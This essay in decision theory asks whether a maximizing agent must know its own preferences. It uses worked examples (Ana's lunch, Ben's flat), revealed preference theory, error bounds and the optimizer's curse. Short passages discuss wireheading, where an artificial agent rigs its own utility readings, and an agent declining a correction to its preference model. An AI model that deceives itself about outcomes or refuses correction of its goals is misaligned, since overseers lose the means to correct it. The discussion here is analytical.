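# Must a maximizing agent know its own preferences, or only believe that its model of them is true?

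## The question and the terms it needs

Economics and decision theory describe a rational agent as one that ranks its options and takes whichever it ranks highest. This description assumes that the agent has access to its own ranking. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a textbook chapter on the foundations of economics, lists this among the assumptions economists mostly leave implicit. Economists treat preferences as "given", meaning that people's preferences are fixed and known to them before they choose. Models that allow for ignorance usually limit it to facts outside the agent. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, points out that agents in traditional models know what they like and are unsure only about the state of the world.

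Real people do not always know their own preferences. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) report in *Preference Discovery* that one of them had not eaten celeriac until a few years earlier and expected to dislike it. She tried it and now enjoys "a more efficient level of celeriac consumption". Her earlier choices were not irrational, because she ranked the vegetables as best she could and ate the ones at the top. But her ranking was wrong about celeriac, so she missed something she would have enjoyed.

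If people know their preferences, an economist who sees a shopper choose leeks over celeriac can infer that she prefers leeks, and probably that leeks are the better purchase for her. If people may be mistaken, the economist learns only what the shopper believes about her preferences. Watching her for longer doesn't fix this. As Delaney and colleagues argue, a person who stops trying new things also stops learning, so her choices look settled whether or not she knows her own tastes. *Choice at Finite Capacity* (2026) treats the fixed utility in textbooks as a special case for a related reason. Holding a consumer's tastes fixed assumes that she has finished learning, which is a fair idealization only if her surroundings have stayed the same for long enough.

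To get what it most prefers, an agent might need to know its preferences. It might need only a true belief about them, however it came by that belief. Or perhaps any belief about them will do, even a false one.

### Preferences and utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that X is better than Y, which refers to no agent. An agent's preference relation is the collection of all such comparisons over a set of options. Strict preference means that the agent ranks X above Y, indifference means that it ranks them equally, and weak preference covers both cases.

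Theorists usually impose two conditions on the relation. Completeness requires that for any two options the agent weakly prefers one to the other. Transitivity requires that an agent who weakly prefers X to Y, and Y to Z, also weakly prefers X to Z. People often seem to violate completeness, since they cannot say which of two things they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that in some of these cases the person does have a complete ranking and could find it by observation, introspection or inference. If so, a person can have a preference without being aware of it.

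A utility function turns a preference ranking into numbers. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains this with a woman named Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, putting better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row. She then numbers the rows, giving higher rows higher numbers. Any such numbering is a utility function for Jill. The numbers show only where each option falls in her ranking. They do not measure pleasure, and they are not her reason for choosing one option over another.

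### Ana's lunch

Ana chooses lunch every day from the same three dishes. She has eaten the stew and the soup many times but has never tried the curry.

| Dish | True utility (U) | Ana's model (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Stew | 6 | 6 |
| Curry | 9 | 3 |
| Soup | 4 | 4 |

The right-hand column is Ana's preference model, M, which is her representation of how much she prefers each dish. The middle column is her true utility, U, which M is supposed to match. Ana has only M to go by, so each day she eats the stew and gets 6, which is 3 less than the best dish would give her. She doesn't notice the loss because the stew is exactly as good as she expects and she never orders the better dish.

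Economists who study this problem use different terms for the same distinction. Delaney and colleagues write about believed and true preferences, and Kapera (2024), in *Learning, experimentation and the convergence of the discovered preferences*, writes about "interim" and "real" ones. It is harder to say what determines U, and Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, doubts that people have a true self that could hold true preferences. In the lunch example, the middle column is a stipulation.

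Ana is mistaken only about her own taste. She may know the recipe, the price and the cook, unlike the ordinary customer who orders the wrong thing because the menu is misleading. Cooke calls this kind of predicament "taste uncertainty" when the person is aware of it, and he stresses that it can persist even when she has perfect information about the outside world. His example is a commuter who knows how she feels about buses but has never taken an Uber.

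The example also makes learning easier for Ana than it would be in real life, because the dishes never vary, her tastes don't change, and she doesn't get bored of stew. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2018), in *Preference Discovery*, an earlier version of the same paper, similarly imagine a consumer who has stable inborn tastes, does not yet know them, and never forgets one she has learned. They chose assumptions that make learning as easy as possible, so that if it still fails, bad memory and changing tastes can't be the cause.

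### What a correct model has to get right

Ana's model can be correct without containing the numbers 6, 9 and 4. Suppose it assigned 32 to stew, 38 to curry and 28 to soup, doubling each true utility and adding 20. She would make all the same choices, and the new numbers would not misrepresent any fact about her.

The reason lies in how theorists obtain the numbers in the first place. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences over gambles obey certain axioms, then some utility function represents the agent as ranking gambles by expected utility, that is, by the utility of each outcome weighted by its probability. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, a survey of the field, sets out how far this pins the function down. It is unique up to positive affine transformation: if U represents the agent, then so does

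aU + b, for any positive number a and any number b,

and no other function does. Temperature works in the same way, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ by a factor and a constant and describe the same weather. Buchak adds that whatever rescaling fails to preserve, such as which option has utility zero, does not count as a real fact about the agent's utilities.

Rescaling preserves the relative size of the gaps between utilities. On Ana's true scale, curry beats stew by 3 and stew beats soup by 2, a ratio of 1.5. On the rescaled version, the gaps are 6 and 4, so the ratio is still 1.5. This ratio determines which gamble between curry and soup is exactly as good for Ana as stew for certain. On her true scale, it is a 40% chance of curry with soup otherwise, because 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6. The same gamble matches stew on the rescaled version, because 0.4 × 38 + 0.6 × 28 = 32.

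A model that only preserves the order of Ana's preferences is not enough when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a model assigns 6 to stew, 7 to curry and 4 to soup. It ranks the dishes correctly, so Ana will choose perfectly from the menu. But suppose she is offered a coin toss between curry and soup in place of the stew. By her true utilities the toss is worth 6.5, and she should take it. By this model it is worth only 5.5, less than the stew's 6, so she will turn it down. How much a model must get right therefore depends on what the agent will use it for. A model fit for every gamble has to equal U up to rescaling, while a model for choosing among certain outcomes needs at most the right order.

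Ana's actual model fails on both counts. It ranks curry last when curry belongs first. Rescaling cannot correct the numbers either. Her figures for stew and soup already match the true ones, so the only rescaling that preserves them is to multiply by 1 and add 0, which leaves curry at 3.

The 3 a day that she loses also depends on the scale. Doubling all the utilities would double the loss to 6, but on any scale she loses one and a half times the difference between stew and soup. For the same reason, subtracting M from U, dish by dish, makes sense only when both are on a common scale. Here the two dishes she is right about provide that scale.

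### Two ways of maximizing

Ana maximizes in one sense but not in another. Subjective maximizing is choosing the option that is best by the agent's own beliefs and model, and Ana does this at every lunch. Objective maximizing is choosing the option that is in fact best by the agent's true utility, which she has never done.

Decision theorists also use "objective" and "subjective" to draw a different distinction. Buchak calls utility objective if it is a single function that everyone ought to maximize, and subjective if each person has their own. Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 proposal that the utility of wealth is its logarithm is an example of objective utility. Both of Ana's columns are subjective in this sense, because one describes her tastes and the other describes what she believes her tastes are.

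Buchak also distinguishes two readings of "maximize expected utility", and this distinction bears more directly on Ana. The narrow reading is "given your utility function, maximize its expectation", and the wide one is "be such that there is a utility function whose expectation you maximize". Ana satisfies the wide reading because M is such a function. Whether she satisfies the narrow one depends on which column counts as her utility function, and if it is U, she fails to do so every day.

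The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem removes one demand for self-knowledge, but it doesn't settle the whole question. An agent need not find her utilities by introspection, since a theorist can work them out from her preferences between pairs of options. The norm of maximizing one's own utility is then workable, in Buchak's words, "even if an agent's utility function is opaque to her". But the procedure starts from the pairwise preferences and can't check them. If Ana is asked to compare the dishes and gambles over them, she will put stew above curry and soup above curry, and the resulting function will be M. Someone who thinks that utility is nothing over and above such comparisons will say that M is her utility and that she made no mistake. Anyone who thinks she is missing out on the curry has to say that the comparisons themselves can be wrong.

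### Belief, credence and knowledge

The simplest attitude Ana can have to her model is outright belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) distinguishes this from merely being fairly confident, and describes it as closer to being sure of something or committed to it. In the table, Ana believes her model outright. She has 3 down for the curry and treats that as settled.

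Most people are less certain about food they have never eaten. Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Ana might have a high credence that she would like curry less than stew, without being certain. Kapera (2022), in *Learning own preferences through consumption*, builds a theory of the consumer on this idea. His consumer has a probability measure over all the preference relations that might turn out to be hers, rather than a single relation. If Ana is sure that she prefers stew to soup, and we ignore ties, three rankings remain possible, with curry at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. She would divide her credence among them.

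A justified belief is one that the agent has good reason to hold, whether or not it is true. Ana's belief about the curry is false, but it could well be justified. Perhaps she has disliked every spicy dish she ever ate, and a friend who has always shared her tastes sent the curry back.

Knowledge requires truth, justification and something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the Indian philosopher Dharmottara, who wrote around 770. Travellers looking for water on a hot day see a mirage and take it for water. When they reach the spot, they find water there, under a rock. Their belief that there was water in that place was true and justified, but few philosophers would say that they knew it, because they were right by luck. Epistemologists have not agreed on exactly how to state the missing condition. Here, knowledge means justified true belief whose truth is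 not a matter of luck. An agent knows its preferences when its model of them is correct, it has good reason to rely on the model, and the match between the model and the preferences is not a matter of luck.

### Three questions in place of one

"Does the agent need to know its preferences?" has no single answer, because it matters what the knowledge is supposed to be for.

An agent might need a model of its preferences in order to choose. Without one, it would have nothing to rank the dishes by. Ana's model, M, is inaccurate, yet she orders lunch without difficulty. It is hard to see how M's being true would make choosing easier for her, since she would consult it in exactly the same way.

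Success is different, because how well Ana eats depends on U. The match between M and U must therefore matter, though the model with curry at 7 suggests that it may not need to be complete. It is also still unclear whether a true belief is enough for success, or whether justification or knowledge would get her a better lunch than a lucky guess that put the curry on top.

An agent may see no reason to test its model, even when the model is wrong. Ana expects, based on M, that she would lose 3 by eating curry instead of stew, so she doesn't think it worth trying. In fact she would gain 3, and more on every later day. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2025), in *A Theory of Preference Discovery*, argue that such cases are to be expected wherever people have to learn their tastes by experience, because trying something new means giving up something else. In their theory, people learn some of their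 tastes and never learn others. Their choices settle down, though not necessarily on what they truly prefer, and the loss from bad choices shrinks over time but need not reach zero. Ana could eat a thousand more bowls of stew, each worth exactly the 6 she expected, and have no more evidence about the curry.

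## What could make an agent's model of its preferences false

Ana is mistaken about the curry only because her table has a column for true utility. Revealed preference theory, a tradition in economics, would remove that column. It holds that to prefer stew to curry is just to choose stew when both are available. Ana chooses stew every day, so she prefers it. Her model, M, also ranks stew first, and because she always acts on M, it can't differ from her choices. On this view, M can't be false, Ana has nothing to discover about her preferences, and there is no point in asking whether she knows them or only believes something about them.

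If that is right, the whole inquiry ends here. So it matters how much a theorist can really get out of an agent's choices.

### From choices to a utility function

Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, set out the formal part. Take a finite set of options and every menu that one could make from them. A choice function, c, gives the one option that the agent would take from each menu. The choices are consistent if removing options that the agent didn't take never changes what she takes. In symbols,

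if menu A is part of menu B, and c(B) is in A, then c(A) = c(B).

Ana passes this test. She takes stew from the full menu and still takes it when the soup or the curry runs out. When the stew runs out, she takes soup. A diner who ordered stew from the full menu but switched to curry when the soup ran out would fail.

Choices are consistent in this sense exactly when there is a ranking whose top option on any menu is the one the agent takes. The ranking places X above Y if she takes X when offered only those two. Suppose she takes X over Y and Y over Z, and we offer her all three. She can't take Y, because she would then have to take it over X when Z is removed, and she can't take Z, because she would then have to take it over Y when X is removed. So she takes X, and must still take it when Y is removed, which puts X above Z. The ranking is therefore transitive. Whatever she takes from a longer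 menu must also be her choice when paired with any other item on it, so it ranks highest on that menu. If we give higher-ranked options higher numbers, those numbers are a utility function that she maximizes.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem covers gambles, so it needs stronger conditions. Starmer (2004), in *Friedman's Risky Methodology*, describes a typical set of three. Ordering requires a complete and transitive ranking of all gambles. Continuity requires that, for any three ranked options, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. These two conditions let a theorist assign a number to every gamble. Independence requires that an agent who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. When independence is added, the number for a gamble is its expected utility.

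A theorist could apply this to Ana by offering her either soup for certain or a gamble between stew and curry, and changing the odds until she was indifferent. According to her model, she would be indifferent at a one-third chance of stew, because 1/3 × 6 + 2/3 × 3 = 4. If stew is set at 1 and curry at 0, soup is 1/3, and these numbers are M on another scale. According to her true utilities, no odds would make her indifferent, because every gamble between stew at 6 and curry at 9 is better than soup at 4.

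### Maximizing with no model at all

These proofs don't describe what goes on inside the agent, who may maximize a function that she has never represented to herself. The economist Milton Friedman defended this way of theorizing in 1953 with the example of an expert billiard player, in a passage that Evonomics reprints. The player makes his shots as if he knew the mathematical formulas for the paths of the balls. Nobody thinks that he works through them, but economists can still predict his shots by assuming that he does, because he wouldn't be an expert unless he could somehow reach much the same result. Friedman and Leonard Savage had made the same defence of expected utility in 1948. Starmer reports that they claimed only that people gamble and buy insurance as if they had consulted a utility curve.

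An agent can choose consistently without knowing its preferences, or even having beliefs about them, since a habit or a trained skill could produce the same behaviour.

The billiard player example is less helpful to someone who wants to show that M can't be false. A billiard player is an expert because he sinks the balls, and whether a ball drops doesn't depend on which shots he calls good. If good play meant whatever shots the player made, every beginner would be an expert. Revealed preference theory treats Ana in a similar way, because it has no standard apart from her own choices for judging whether they turned out badly.

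In *Rejecting Representationalism*, Meacham and Weisberg accept the mathematics of theorems that derive probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences, but reject the common inference that these are the agent's actual beliefs and desires. They point out that one can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it is still a machine. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility, and that someone then replaces his beliefs and desires with Moriarty's but leaves his preferences unchanged. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, though they no longer describe his mind.

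Rubinstein and Salant describe a more extreme case, in which a person has a clear notion of what he desires, and a perfect instrument could measure how happy each option makes him, but a fault in his mental "operating system" makes him always choose the option that makes him least happy. His choices are perfectly consistent, so they maximize a ranking, but that ranking is the reverse of his real one. If he had Ana's true utilities, he would order soup, then stew if there were no soup, and curry only if there were nothing else, so the ranking that the theorem derives from his choices would have soup at the top.

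Meacham and Weisberg argue that it is an empirical claim that the function derived from people's choices describes what they want, and that the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Dieters give in to temptation and afterwards say they acted against their own interests. A defender of the claim can always add the thrill of a bargain or a passing craving to the person's utility, but then utility becomes whatever is left of a preference once belief is taken out, and nobody could fail to maximize it.

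Alternatively, the defender can define utility as the function derived from choices. Ana would then be right about her utility by definition. But she would still enjoy the curry more than the stew, and we would need a word other than "utility" to discuss that.

Moscati, in *Behavioural and Heuristic Models are As-If Models Too*, argues that theories with more psychology in them don't escape these problems, because the mechanisms they describe are also too demanding for real people to carry out, even unconsciously. That is a fair defence of as-if modelling as a tool. But even if a model predicts Ana's orders perfectly, there may be more to her preferences than what she orders.

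### Choices also depend on beliefs

Identifying preferences with choices has a more direct problem. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, takes an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala. Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed. They make the same choice but have opposite preferences, so nobody could infer either man's preference from his choice without knowing what he believes.

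Johanna Thoma, who defends a version of revealed preference, answers that the theorist should describe the options as the agent sees them. Under that description, Tony chose Bella Napoli when Vesuvio was unavailable, while Vincent chose it when Vesuvio was available. Hausman replies that nobody can observe this difference by watching the two men walk into a pizzeria. The theorist has to know their beliefs, but revealed preference was attractive mainly because it seemed to require only observations of behaviour.

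People also have preferences about things they never get to choose. Rubinstein and Salant show this with a game that can be pictured as two friends each picking a restaurant without being able to phone the other. Both would rather meet at the Italian place than at the Thai place, and would rather meet at either than miss each other. Each friend's choices can show only that she wants to go where the other is going, not that she prefers meeting at the Italian place, because she doesn't control where her friend goes. Yet anyone who says the pair would be better off meeting there relies on that preference.

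A simple reading of an agent's choices can fail even when she chooses very systematically. Rubinstein and Salant describe a traveller who first rules out any hotel that has fewer stars and costs more than another, and then applies a complicated rule to the rest. Suppose hotel C is ruled out whenever hotel B is available. The traveller takes A from all three hotels, but when B is full she takes C, even though A is still available, so her choices fail the consistency test. A theorist who knows her procedure can still work out both of its steps from her choices, but one who assumes that she simply takes her favourite cannot. What a theorist can learn from an agent's choices therefore depends on a prior hypothesis about how she makes them.

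Revealed preference theory therefore uses the word "preference" in such a way that the question of whether Ana is right about herself can't arise. That doesn't prove she is right, but anyone who says she is wrong still has to name the fact that makes her wrong, and there are several candidates.

### Four facts that M might have to match

Hausman himself proposes that a preference is a total subjective comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking of options, as the agent understands them, that takes in everything she considers relevant to the choice. A partial ranking, by contrast, might order Jill's options only by how much she would enjoy them, or only by how much they would benefit her uncle. The total ranking, together with the agent's beliefs and constraints, determines what she does. M would then be false if it misdescribed her total ranking. For example, a man might sincerely think he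 ranks a quiet job above a prestigious one, then find when offered both that he doesn't.

This account has trouble explaining Ana's mistake about the curry. Hausman says that a total ranking can rest on ignorance or whim and might collapse on reflection. Ana's total ranking is ill-informed, but it does put stew above curry, and M represents it correctly, so her mistake must be about something else. Hausman notes that preferences among actions depend on preferences among their consequences and on beliefs about those consequences. So one could say that Ana prefers a tastier lunch to a duller one, is right about that, and falsely believes that the curry would be dull. On this reading, her ignorance of her own taste is ignorance about the consequences of ordering.

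A taste the agent already had could also make its model false. The economist Charles Plott proposed the discovered preference hypothesis in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Taken as a claim about what preferences are, it says that people have stable underlying preferences and find out about them through experience. On this view, curry already suits Ana better than stew before she takes a bite, and her first mouthful gives her information about that taste. This account fits her table most naturally, and the models of preference discovery by Delaney and colleagues assume something very like it.

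Discovering a preference is hard to tell apart from forming one. Suppose Ana dislikes her first curry, tolerates the fifth and loves the twentieth. She may have taken twenty meals to discover a taste she always had, or the meals may have given her the taste. Either way, her orders change for a while and then settle, so we can't tell which happened from the fact that they settle. If the meals gave her the taste, M was not false about curry on the first day, though it may have been a poor forecast of her later taste.

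A simpler candidate is experienced satisfaction, meaning how much the agent enjoys what she gets. Ana's 9 for the curry would then stand for the pleasure of eating it. How much she would enjoy it is a fact whether or not she finds out, and this account explains better than the others why she is missing something. But people care about more than their own enjoyment. Hausman's example is Abigail, who wants the Republicans to win back the Senate though she is quite sure the result won't affect her interests. Similarly, if Ana would love the curry but refuses it because it contains meat, a model that ranks it below stew is correct about her preference even though it doesn't describe her pleasure. Satisfaction works as the standard only when nothing else about the choice matters to the agent.

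The last candidate is what the agent would prefer if she were fully informed and had thought the matter through. This seems to get the curry right, since a fully informed Ana knows how it tastes and orders it. It also allows for moral reasons, which enjoyment leaves out. But it turns out to need more than information, as a puzzle about gambling shows. Starmer presents it as four gambles whose prizes depend on chance:

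| Gamble | 10% chance | 1% chance | 89% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $2,500,000 | $0 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $2,500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people choose gamble 1 over gamble 2, and gamble 4 over gamble 3. The independence condition implies that this is a mistake. Gambles 1 and 2 pay the same in the 89% column, as do gambles 3 and 4, so that column shouldn't affect either choice. Without it, the choice between gambles 1 and 2 is identical to the choice between gambles 3 and 4.

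Savage, whose theory contains the condition, made the same pair of choices when he first saw the problem. After thinking again, he decided that he really preferred gamble 3 to gamble 4 and treated his first answer as an error. Maurice Allais, who devised the puzzle, concluded that the condition was wrong. Everyone in this dispute knew the odds and the prizes. Deciding which of Savage's answers gave his true preference requires a standard of good reasoning as well as the facts, and experts disagree about the standard.

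Full information can also remove a preference that the agent has good reason to hold. Suppose Ana wants to try something new just to find out what it is like. A fully informed Ana would have nothing left to find out, so she couldn't share this wish. Yet the real Ana doesn't seem wrong to have it.

### Preferences that are not there yet

All four candidates assume that there is a fact for M to match. Many psychologists doubt this. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe a school of thought on which people build their preferences at the moment of choice, from the task and the information available. Its supporters note that answers change with the wording of a question. In an example Starmer recounts, 72% of one group chose a programme certain to save 200 of 600 people, but only 22% of another group chose the same programme when told that 400 would die. If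 people were choosing by an existing ranking, the wording shouldn't have mattered.

On this view, Ana has no preference between the dishes before lunch for M to describe, and after lunch M only records the preference she has just made up. M could still be wrong as a prediction, since Ana may expect to choose stew tomorrow and then choose curry because the menu describes it well. She would be mistaken about her future behaviour, but not about which dish she preferred, because that question never had a right answer.

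Hoeffler and Ariely think that both camps are right some of the time, because people construct some preferences and already have others. A man who is about to become a father and has never bought a pushchair notices that some are heavy and some are light. Heavy might mean stable, and light might mean easy to steer, so he has to construct a preference by working out which he wants and how much the weight matters to him. A mother who has already owned a heavy one is certain that she wants a light one and looks at nothing else. On this view, Ana has a well-formed preference between stew and soup by now, and M describes it correctly. But she has never tried the curry, so she may not yet have a preference about it that M could get wrong.

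Mandler, in *Economics without Preferences*, goes further and argues that a rational person may never form a preference between some options, however much she learns. When goods offer different kinds of benefit, she can have conflicting views about which is better. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option doesn't settle which she prefers. Someone who can't compare a job abroad with a job near her family may still be unable to after the foreign employer adds a little to the salary. She still has to choose, and a sensible policy is to stick with what she has or take the safest option. Her choice then doesn't show that she thinks that option is better.

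If this is Ana's situation, she orders stew because it is her usual, and M is false because it places curry 3 below stew when she has no ranking of the two. Any single number for curry would be wrong, including 9.

On another view, people have preferences only in fragments. A person has many partial models of her situation, each containing clear preferences and each reliable only in familiar circumstances. If she is asked what she really wants, she may say "money", and repeat it if pressed. But she will say no if asked whether she would want a fortune that she couldn't spend and that made everyone despise her. Her first answer wasn't a lie, but it came from ordinary situations, where money brings other things with it. On this view, she has no complete utility function in her head to know. Someone has to build one by combining the fragments, and the result may depend on how they do it.

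This view came out of work on artificial intelligence. Some methods for teaching a machine what a person wants assume that the person already knows her true reward function, a numerical score for outcomes. A machine designed on that assumption would take the second "money" as final, while one designed on the fragment view would keep asking about unfamiliar cases. For Ana, the fragment view means that her "true utility" is partly the product of a method, an idea related to Sugden's doubt about the true self.

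### Evidence about the goal, or the goal itself

Whether M can be false also depends on what the agent uses it for. A thermometer that reads 20 degrees in a room at 17 is wrong, but a thermostat set to 20 in the same room isn't, because its setting is a target for the heating. If the agent treats M as evidence about U, the 3 for curry is an estimate and can be mistaken. If the agent simply pursues M's output, 3 is how much curry is worth to it. An outsider with some other standard might call the number false, as a householder might say that the thermostat is set too high, but the agent isn't trying to meet that standard.

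Only an agent that treats M as evidence of its preferences can have a reason to check whether M describes them correctly. An agent that pursues M's output may still check its arithmetic or its information about the menu, but it has no reason to ask whether curry is really worth 3. LessWrong's *The Utility Function Is Not Up For Grabs* argues that rationality can't dictate what a person wants unless her wants are inconsistent or she was wrong about what she wanted. The second exception relies on the same distinction, because it applies only if a person can think she wants something without wanting it.

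This is easy to confuse with another distinction, which JGWeissman (2010) draws for an artificial agent in *Maximise Expected Utility, not Expected Perception of Utility*. The agent's designer has a utility function in mind and gives the agent a procedure that computes utility from what the agent currently knows. If the agent picks whichever action will make that procedure return the highest number afterwards, it will go wrong as soon as it has a chance to deceive itself.

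Suppose a hypnotist offers to serve Ana soup, worth 4 to her, and leave her convinced that she has had a lunch worth 9. Otherwise she can have stew, worth 6. If she maximizes how highly she will later rate her lunch, she will choose the hypnotist, because 9 is more than 6. People who work on artificial agents call this failure wireheading. To avoid it, JGWeissman proposes that the agent use its present calculation to value what would really happen. Ana then compares 4 with 6 and has the stew.

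The remedy stops Ana from fooling herself about lunch, because she now judges real lunches instead of later impressions of them. But she still judges them by M, which gives the curry 3, so the remedy doesn't correct her view of the curry. Whether she could ever have a reason to revise that number depends on what she thinks the number is.

Suppose someone offers to correct M for free, with complete reliability. If Ana treats M as evidence and thinks it might be wrong, she should accept. If she wants high readings, she would prefer a faulty M that gives every dish 100. If her goal is M's present output, she should refuse, because she can foresee that a corrected model might have her order curry at every lunch from then on, and by her present model each of those lunches would be 3 worse.

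## How wrong the model can be before the agent does worse

Suppose some fact does determine Ana's true utilities. Her model puts the curry at 3 instead of 9, so she orders the stew and loses 3 units of utility a day. If the model put the curry at 6.1, 7 or 500, it would still be false, but she would order the curry and lose nothing. As long as she is right about the other two dishes, any number above the stew's 6 ranks the curry first.

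In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) make the same point about firms that test several versions of a product and adopt whichever did best. A firm's regret is the difference between what the best version would have earned and what the adopted one earns. Regret is therefore zero exactly when the firm adopts the best version, even if all its estimates are wrong.

How much Ana has to get right also depends on the menu. On days when the curry runs out, she does as well with her actual model as she would with a perfect one. If two dishes were almost equally good, a tiny error could make her choose the worse one, but she would lose only a tiny amount. So the size of an error limits how much she can lose by it.

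### The most that an error can cost

Let ε be the size of the largest error in M, whether M is too high or too low. Then M(x) is within ε of U(x) for every option x. Call the best option a, and call the option that the agent chooses b. The limit follows from three inequalities:

- U(b) ≥ M(b) − ε, because M overrates b by at most ε.
- M(b) ≥ M(a), because otherwise the agent would have chosen a.
- M(a) ≥ U(a) − ε, because M underrates a by at most ε.

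Together they give

U(b) ≥ M(b) − ε ≥ M(a) − ε ≥ U(a) − 2ε.

The chosen option is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one.

Ana's largest error is 6, on the curry, so the bound is 12, but her actual loss is only 3. The bound is uninformative here, since choosing even the soup, the worst dish on the menu, would mean a loss of only 5. It is loose because it allows for the worst case, in which M underrates the best option by ε and overrates the chosen one by ε. Ana's exact loss is the amount by which M underrates the curry (6), plus the amount by which it overrates the stew (0), minus the margin by which it places stew above curry (3).

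The loss would reach the bound if M gave both the stew and the curry 7.5 and Ana broke the tie by ordering stew. The largest error would be 1.5, and she would lose 3, twice that. If every error were smaller than 1.5, she would always order the curry. In general, an agent always picks the best option if its model's largest error is less than half the gap between the best option and the next best.

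The bound also extends to an agent that makes one choice after another. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that maximizes perfectly but has a utility function that is off by up to ε at each step. It also discounts the future, so that utility one step later counts for only a fraction γ as much. They show that this agent loses at most

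2ε / (1 − γ).

When γ is 0, only the present counts, and the bound is the same as for a single choice. When γ is 0.9, the bound is 20ε, which is ten times larger. The most the agent could get in total is also ten times larger, so the share it can lose to the error doesn't grow.

Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove a similar result for agents that estimate the long-run value of each situation they might reach. They show that small errors in these estimates can't make performance arbitrarily bad, because the loss per step is at most about twice the error. But they warn that a small loss doesn't always mean the agent came close to succeeding. Suppose an agent's only goal is ten steps away and each step of delay halves its value. A goal worth 1 on arrival is then worth about 0.001 at the start. An error of that size could stop the agent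 from ever setting out, though its loss, measured from the start, would be only about 0.001.

Another difficulty, which Singh and Yee credit to Williams and Baird, is that calculating the bound requires knowing ε, which in turn requires knowing the true values. Ana can't confirm that her largest error is 6 without knowing what the curry is worth to her. Singh and Yee avoid this problem by checking the agent's estimates against one another and against the payoffs of its actions, which they assume it knows. That won't help Ana, because she is wrong about a payoff. The bound limits her loss whether or not she knows it, but she can rely on it only if she has some independent reason to think that M is roughly right.

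### When the right order is not enough

Ana's coin toss between curry and soup showed that an agent can turn down a good gamble even when its model ranks the outcomes in the right order. Such a model can also lead an agent to accept a bad one.

Ben is looking for a flat. His current flat is worth 0 to him, one round the corner is worth 0.9, and one by the river is worth 1. His model ranks the three correctly and has the right values for the best and worst, but it gives the flat round the corner only 0.5. He can take that flat today, or let it go and apply for the one by the river, with a 70% chance of getting it and a 30% chance of staying where he is.

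| | Flat round the corner | Applying for the river flat |
|---|---|---|
| By Ben's model | 0.5 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |
| By his true utilities | 0.9 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 |

Ben applies for the river flat and loses 0.2 in expected utility. He knows how he ranks the three flats, but he doesn't realize how close the second is to the first, and a decision about risk depends on that closeness.

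He would make the same mistake whenever his chance of getting the river flat was between 50% and 90%. Above 90% he would be right to apply, and below 50% he would not apply even if he followed his own model. His loss is 0.9 minus the chance, so it is almost 0.4 when the chance is just over 50%. If every chance from 0 to 100% were equally likely, he would choose wrongly 40% of the time, and his average loss over all cases would be 0.08.

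The 2ε bound still holds for gambles. The error in a gamble's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the errors in its outcomes' utilities, so it can't exceed the largest of them. But with gambles, any error in the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities can lead to a loss. If Ben's model gave the flat round the corner 0.89, he would still choose wrongly when his chance was between 89% and 90%. He would lose less than 0.01, and he might never face such a choice.

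### Why the best-looking option tends to disappoint

Ana's model is wrong about one dish. Now suppose she guesses from descriptions how much she would like several new dishes, and that her guesses are right on average, no more likely to be too high than too low. If she chooses the dish with the highest guess, she will tend to like it less than she guessed, because the highest guess is more likely to be one that was too high.

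*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an agent who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. An option can have the highest estimate because it is good or because the agent has overestimated it, so she tends to pick an overestimate.

They illustrate this with three options that are all worth 0. The agent's estimates have independent errors that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an agent who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. With more options, a very large error is more likely. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook figure of about 2 standard deviations for the average overestimate with 30 options.

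The effect is weaker when the options really differ. Smith and Winkler simulated this too, but a mistake in their program made the disappointment look much smaller than it was. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the mistake after Tim Nieman, a consultant, pointed it out. Some of the corrected results are below, with gaps and disappointment in standard deviations of the estimation error.

| Gap between one option and the next | Average disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
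|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

For a gap of 1, the original paper had given an average disappointment of only 0.22.

Disappointment is the difference between what the agent expected from the chosen option and what she got. Loss is the difference between what she got and the best she could have had. In the top row, the agent is as disappointed as she can be but loses nothing, because the other options were no better. If Ana's model gave the curry 12, she would order it, find it worth 9 and be disappointed by 3, but she would still have made the best choice. With her actual model, she is never disappointed, but every day she gets less than she could have. This difference also affects which errors she can correct through experience.

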